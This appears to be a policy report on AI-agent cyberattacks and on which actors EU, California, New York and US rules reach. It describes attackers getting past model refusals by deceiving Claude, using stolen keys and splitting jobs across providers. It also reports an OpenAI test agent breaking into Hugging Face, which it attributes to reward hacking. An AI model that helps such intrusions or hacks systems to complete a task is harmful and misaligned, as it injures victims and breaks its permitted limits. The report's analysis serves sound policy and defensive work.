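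The system monitors popular web software for security fixes. When developers release a fix, the system's agents work out which flaw it repairs, write an attack and launch it automatically. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google found the system on an exposed server along with data taken from victims. The hackers were mostly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

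exploit_agent used several frontier models together with models that the hackers hosted themselves. The BOSSAI operator also combined the two kinds, with commercial models for construction and local ones for attacks. A builder who does this can give each job to the best model that will accept it, and no provider sees the whole operation. Better refusals in one closed model would then push only some of the jobs onto weaker models. It would still make the agent worse if the refused job was the hardest one.

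Google believes this was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end, with no person taking part at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Three months earlier, TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* had used nearly the same description for a different operation, which involved eight AI models and open-source software. Google had said in September that it had not yet observed fully autonomous attack systems in use, so it either judged the Taiwan attack less autonomous or hadn't observed it. Anthropic had claimed only that GTG-1002's attack was "largely" free of human intervention. Whichever attack came first, at least two groups apparently reached this level of automation within a few months.

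The system runs without restraint and leaves many traces, which makes it easier to detect for now. It also works only on websites that haven't installed the latest fixes. Riley adds that Google expects attackers to like this approach despite these limits, because starting from a published fix leaves them far less to search than looking for unknown flaws.

Broader figures suggest that attacks are speeding up, but they don't isolate the effect of agents. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. Attackers without agents and better detection may each account for some of that rise. Otto also describes what happened after developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21. Hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days, but most were probably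 AI-generated and most didn't work. Attempted attacks can therefore increase much more than successful ones.

### OpenAI's agent and Hugging Face

These attackers all intended to break in, and they used models that other organisations had trained. During testing in July 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, one of the few companies that train frontier models, broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open-weight models. Nobody intended the attack, and according to Otto it did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

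Gizmodo mentions a later hack by OpenAI's agents that the company had reportedly known about for some time before the press found out, and blames such incidents on "reward-hacking bots". Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't want. An agent that learns to complete tasks by any means that works may hack somebody else's computer to do so. CyberScoop reported that California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer.

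Scaffolding skill and the availability of open weights played no part in this breach. A frontier developer already has the model and the engineers, and it runs its agents very many times. If one run in a million ended in a break-in, a company would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one over 100,000 test runs, and a 63% chance over a million. A careful company can therefore be more likely to cause harm in a given year than a malicious amateur whose agent rarely works.

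The training threshold does help here, because it keeps the number of such companies small. California knew whom to sue, but Google could say only that exploit_agent's builders probably spoke Russian. A rule on how developers contain their agents during tests could reduce this kind of risk.

### What the incidents cannot show

Investigators' records are a poor sample of what attackers do with agents. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. The novice who used both Claude and Codex left evidence split between two companies, and an attacker who runs a model locally leaves no evidence with any provider. Acronis and Google learned about BOSSAI and exploit_agent because both sets of attackers left a server exposed, so more careful builders may be missing from the records.

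This can badly distort a comparison between closed and open-weight models. If N attacks take place and investigators learn of each with probability d, the expected number of known cases is

K = N × d

Suppose investigators learn of half the attacks that use a closed model through an API, but only one in fifty of those that use a local model. Ten known API attacks would then imply about 20 in total, while two known local-model attacks would imply about 100. Nobody knows the real probabilities. Claude's prominence in the public record may owe as much to Anthropic's willingness to publish as to attackers' preferences.

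Other sources fill some of the gaps. Cisco's security group Talos collected prompts from attackers' own machines, which ran tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses these logs, which cover several companies' products. The logs concern cloud-based AI, so they don't provide the missing evidence on local models.

Failures are even harder to count. Acronis calls the failure rate of AI agents "severely underreported". If someone downloads PentAGI, fails to break into anything and gives up, there is no victim, so no investigator writes a report. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were the most notable and novel it had seen, and says that they are not typical. They show that such attacks are possible, but not what share of attempts succeed. That share is close to p in the formula for the overall risk, so the incidents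 can't provide a value for p.

The investigators have interests of their own. Acronis, Cisco and Google, which owns the incident-response company Mandiant, all sell security products, and a frightening case helps them find customers. Anthropic's position is more mixed, because a report on misuse of Claude is embarrassing but also shows that its monitoring works. Anthropic ends its 2025 report by arguing that defenders need Claude to protect themselves. These interests are a reason to put more weight on the logs and victim counts than on statements that everything has changed, but they don't mean the facts are wrong. Acronis in particular gives plenty of space to its attacker's failures, which make him look less dangerous.

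It is also hard to know what the same people would have done without AI. Anthropic tries to judge how much Claude added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it can't rerun the operation with people alone. Most of the attacks began with familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails and outdated software. An extortion gang could have carried out some of the same thefts without AI, but more slowly. AI probably made a large difference for the activist who worked alone against 42 organisations.

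The harm was serious but limited. Attackers stole private data, demanded money and spied on governments. The nearest thing to physical danger in Anthropic's hacking cases came when extortionists claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. None of the cases came close to a catastrophe, and they provide little direct evidence about harms that would need a much more capable model. They mainly show that commercial models, and even weak local ones, are already good enough for data theft from poorly protected organisations.

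### The cases compared

Every attacker in the table had a working scaffold, partly because attackers who never got an agent to work would not appear in public reports. Those who did mainly struggled to find a capable model that would comply with their requests, keep access to it, and distinguish real results from fabricated ones.

| Case and builder | Model and access | Scaffold | Result | Main limits |
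|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI: one person in Taiwan | Commercial models for construction; local models without refusals for attacks | Twelve agents, with open-source testing platforms | Data or access at about 10 of hundreds of targets | Refusals, weaker models, little computing power |
| GTG-1002: Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude, through deception about the purpose | Claude Code, open-source tools and a custom program | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Invented results; detection and bans |
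| GTG-20006: suspected Russian state group | Claude | Custom workflows in Claude Code | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records | People still chose targets; Anthropic's intervention |
| GTG-10007: Chinese-speaking group that included students | Claude | Custom research and attack workflows | Several break-ins among about 50 targets; new flaws in network devices | People still took part in break-ins; Anthropic's intervention |
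| GTG-50014: ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude, partly through stolen keys | Separate tools and workflows for each affiliate | Over a terabyte from one victim; data from about 200 customers of another | Need for stolen credentials; bans |
| GTG-50020: Russian-speaking extortionist | Claude and stolen keys for several providers | Public testing platform and custom workflows | About 26 gigabytes from one victim | No success in reaching an unreleased model |
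| GTG-50029: one French-speaking activist | Claude through stolen keys | Custom tools and a public framework | Internal access at 14 or more of 42 targets | Dependence on a supply of keys; Anthropic's intervention |
| exploit_agent: Russian-speaking hackers | Several frontier models and locally hosted ones | Automated system of several agents | Data from victims, with French websites the main interest | Noisy traces; reliance on flaws with published fixes |
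| Hugging Face breach: OpenAI, by accident | OpenAI's own model | OpenAI's own agent, during testing | Break-in at Hugging Face | No hostile goal or chosen target |

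## Which actors current laws reach

Breaking into someone else's network is a crime in most countries, with or without AI. AI laws are meant to apply before a break-in happens, by placing duties on people who train models, release them, sell access to them or build products on them. The laws now in force in Europe and California apply mainly to companies that train and release large models. In 2026 the US government also began to control who could use some closed models. None of these measures regulates scaffolds as a category, although European rules on AI products cover some agents.

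### Europe's rules for models

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for "AI systems", the products people build with models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. The provider (the company that puts the model on the European market) must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

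The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which can be before training starts. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 27, contains the same threshold.

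A provider can try to show that its model is less capable than the leading ones, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less compute. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can decide whether it is designated. A model can therefore come under the stricter rules because it works well as an agent, but the duties fall on its provider, not on people who write scaffolds for it.

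Uploading weights for public download counts as putting a model on the market, wherever the developer is based. A free and open-source licence exempts the developer from some paperwork, but only if the model has no systemic risk.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has few people to do this, with 36 in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

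### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who trains another company's model further could become responsible for the result. The Act doesn't specify when. According to the European Commission, it happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines offer a rough test:

C_mod > C_orig / 3

C_mod is the compute used to modify the model, and C_orig is the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know C_orig and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects few current modifications to exceed the limit.

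The test measures how much computation a change takes, and some worrying changes take very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200. A regulator could argue that this significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but the change used far less than a third of the original compute.

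The count also leaves out most of the computation behind a distilled model. A developer has to include the computation used to generate its private synthetic training data, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

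Those risks involve harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among them a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention. A model needs some kind of scaffold to do that, but the law doesn't cover most people who build scaffolds. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Someone who only lightly fine-tunes another developer's model doesn't qualify.

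New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's financial regulator can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than 1% of the estimated cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, so bad publicity may deter a frontier developer more than the fine.

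### An agent built on Kimi K3

Suppose a small European company downloads Kimi K3, post-trains it with 10^21 operations, and sells it in a scaffold as a general office agent. At the speed and price assumed earlier for Thomson, the post-training takes about 190 chip-hours and costs about $1,000.

K3's pretraining probably took between 6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations. The company would become a provider of the model only if it used at least a third of that compute, which is 2 × 10^24 operations at the low end. It used 2,000 times less. Its compute is also below the strictest fallback limit, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, so it would not become a provider even if nobody could estimate K3's compute. If K3 took 2 × 10^25 operations, the company could spend about $6 million on post-training before it reached the one-third threshold.

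Selling the agent makes the company the provider of an AI system under the EU AI Act. It must not sell an agent that manipulates people harmfully, and the agent must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines also require an agent to disclose whom it is acting for. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, begin on December 2, 2027. Draft guidance would treat a product as high-risk if its provider describes it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses, so the company would probably exclude them in its documents. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines the rules under which a customer who then adapted the agent for recruitment could become its provider.

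Moonshot's duties depend on how much compute it used to train K3, which it has not disclosed. If Moonshot had clearly excluded Europe when it released K3, the company selling the agent there would also count as the model's provider.

| Duty | Who has it in this example |
|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of K3's training data (EU) | Moonshot |
| Testing K3, reducing its risks and reporting incidents (EU) | Moonshot, if K3 is above 10^25 operations or the Commission designates it |
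| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (EU) | The company |
| Meeting the high-risk requirements (EU) | The company, from December 2027, if the agent is intended for such a use |
| Publishing a safety framework (California and New York) | Nobody, because K3 is probably below 10^26 operations |
| Testing the finished agent for hacking ability | Nobody, unless the high-risk rules apply |
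| Monitoring the copies of K3 that other people run | Nobody |

The missing test is a real gap. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of released weights doesn't carry over to versions that other people fine-tune or wrap in an agent. If K3 has systemic risk, Moonshot has to consider its use in agents generally, but it can't test a scaffold that somebody writes a year later. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code for model providers acknowledges this difficulty and concentrates on safeguards before release.

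If the builder is a criminal who never sells the agent, regulators have no product to inspect. Prosecutors can still bring charges if the builder uses the agent in an attack and police can find them.

### American control over access

The US government has concentrated on who can use the most capable closed models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing such models. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the framework as giving the government access up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from an existing or new statute.

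On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards rather than a formal test or agreed threshold. The decision also came after customers had begun to rely on the model.

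Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, and Lawfare's analysis also concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

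These measures show that a government can change access to a closed model within days, because one company controls the servers. They are much less useful once somebody publishes equivalent weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, and quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Moonshot published K3 in July, the same month Anthropic's models returned.

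In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models instead, according to The Record. The chairs' report says that many American companies have adopted the Chinese models and that removing them later would take years. The proposal addresses the security of organisations that use these models. It could reduce legitimate use, but attackers could still download the weights.

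### Arguments over training thresholds

The case for regulating at training is mostly practical. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* observes that a developer can measure compute, knows the amount before training, and needs expensive hardware to supply it. The roughly 29,000 chips in the earlier cost example would be hard to hide. New dangerous abilities also tend to appear first in the models of the few companies that attempt such runs. A duty to test and secure a model before release applies while the developer can still keep the weights private.

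Rules of this kind can also cover accidents by the developers themselves, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

One objection is that a fixed number of operations soon stops corresponding to a fixed level of danger. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, the rate used earlier, a model equal to one trained with 10^26 operations needs only

10^26 × 2^(−t/9)

operations t months later. After two years that is about 1.6 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. To keep covering the same dangerous ability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold by about 60% a year. To keep covering only the leading companies, whose training compute grows about fivefold a year, they would have to raise it about fivefold.

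Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. By April 2026, experts expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had still not promised to change the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A higher threshold would let a small office concentrate on frontier models, but would probably exclude K3, which can already attack small, weakly defended networks.

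Training thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a model. An agent can get better results by working longer or making more attempts, and neither adds to its training compute. Large-scale use does need many chips, so a cloud company could notice a customer running thousands of agents. But it would have little reason to notice someone renting one eight-chip server to run K3, since many ordinary customers rent similar servers.

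Supporters of thresholds can reply that these are arguments for adding other tests. Tech Policy Press recommends screening models by compute first, then testing for dangerous abilities and checking later post-training and how the developer releases the model. The EU's power to designate smaller models works somewhat like this. An earlier text of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. New York later repealed and replaced that article.

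Regulating strong models still covers most of an agent's ability, because in the experiments described earlier, a good scaffold rarely lifted a weak model above a much stronger one. Released weights are a bigger problem than scaffolds, because a rule on training gives the regulator only one chance to act. If the developer publishes a dangerous model anyway, or is based outside the regulator's jurisdiction, later users face no comparable check.

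Toh and Jain would deal with this by keeping frontier weights off public download sites and giving vetted organisations recorded access. The proposal needs cooperation from every country with a capable developer. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China's rules on generative AI applied to open and closed models but focused more on matters such as content control than on the dangers of advanced models.

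### What a rule on scaffolds could enforce

A law requiring a licence to write even a basic scaffold would cover much ordinary automation software, and police would have no practical way to detect violations on private computers. People can also build a new scaffold in hours, as in the password-theft case that Google investigated.

Governments could act against published attack frameworks more easily, for instance by ordering a code-sharing site to remove PentAGI. That might delay beginners, but existing copies would remain, and security testers would lose a tool they use legitimately. In the United States, the publisher might argue that the code is protected speech.

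A rule would work better on companies that sell agents or distribute them widely. It could require them to turn on permission checks by default, keep logs and give users a reliable way to stop an agent. An inspector can install the product and see whether it complies. Millions of people already use agents, so such a rule could prevent many accidents. It would do little against malicious users of open-source software, who can remove these features.

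The most enforceable rules against hostile builders would apply to API providers and companies that host open-weight models, because these companies can see an agent's requests even if they never see its scaffold. A law could require them to verify customers' identities and to examine whole series of requests, which could expose attackers who split up their work as GTG-1002 did. Stolen keys would defeat some identity checks, and neither measure would affect someone who runs models locally, like the BOSSAI operator.
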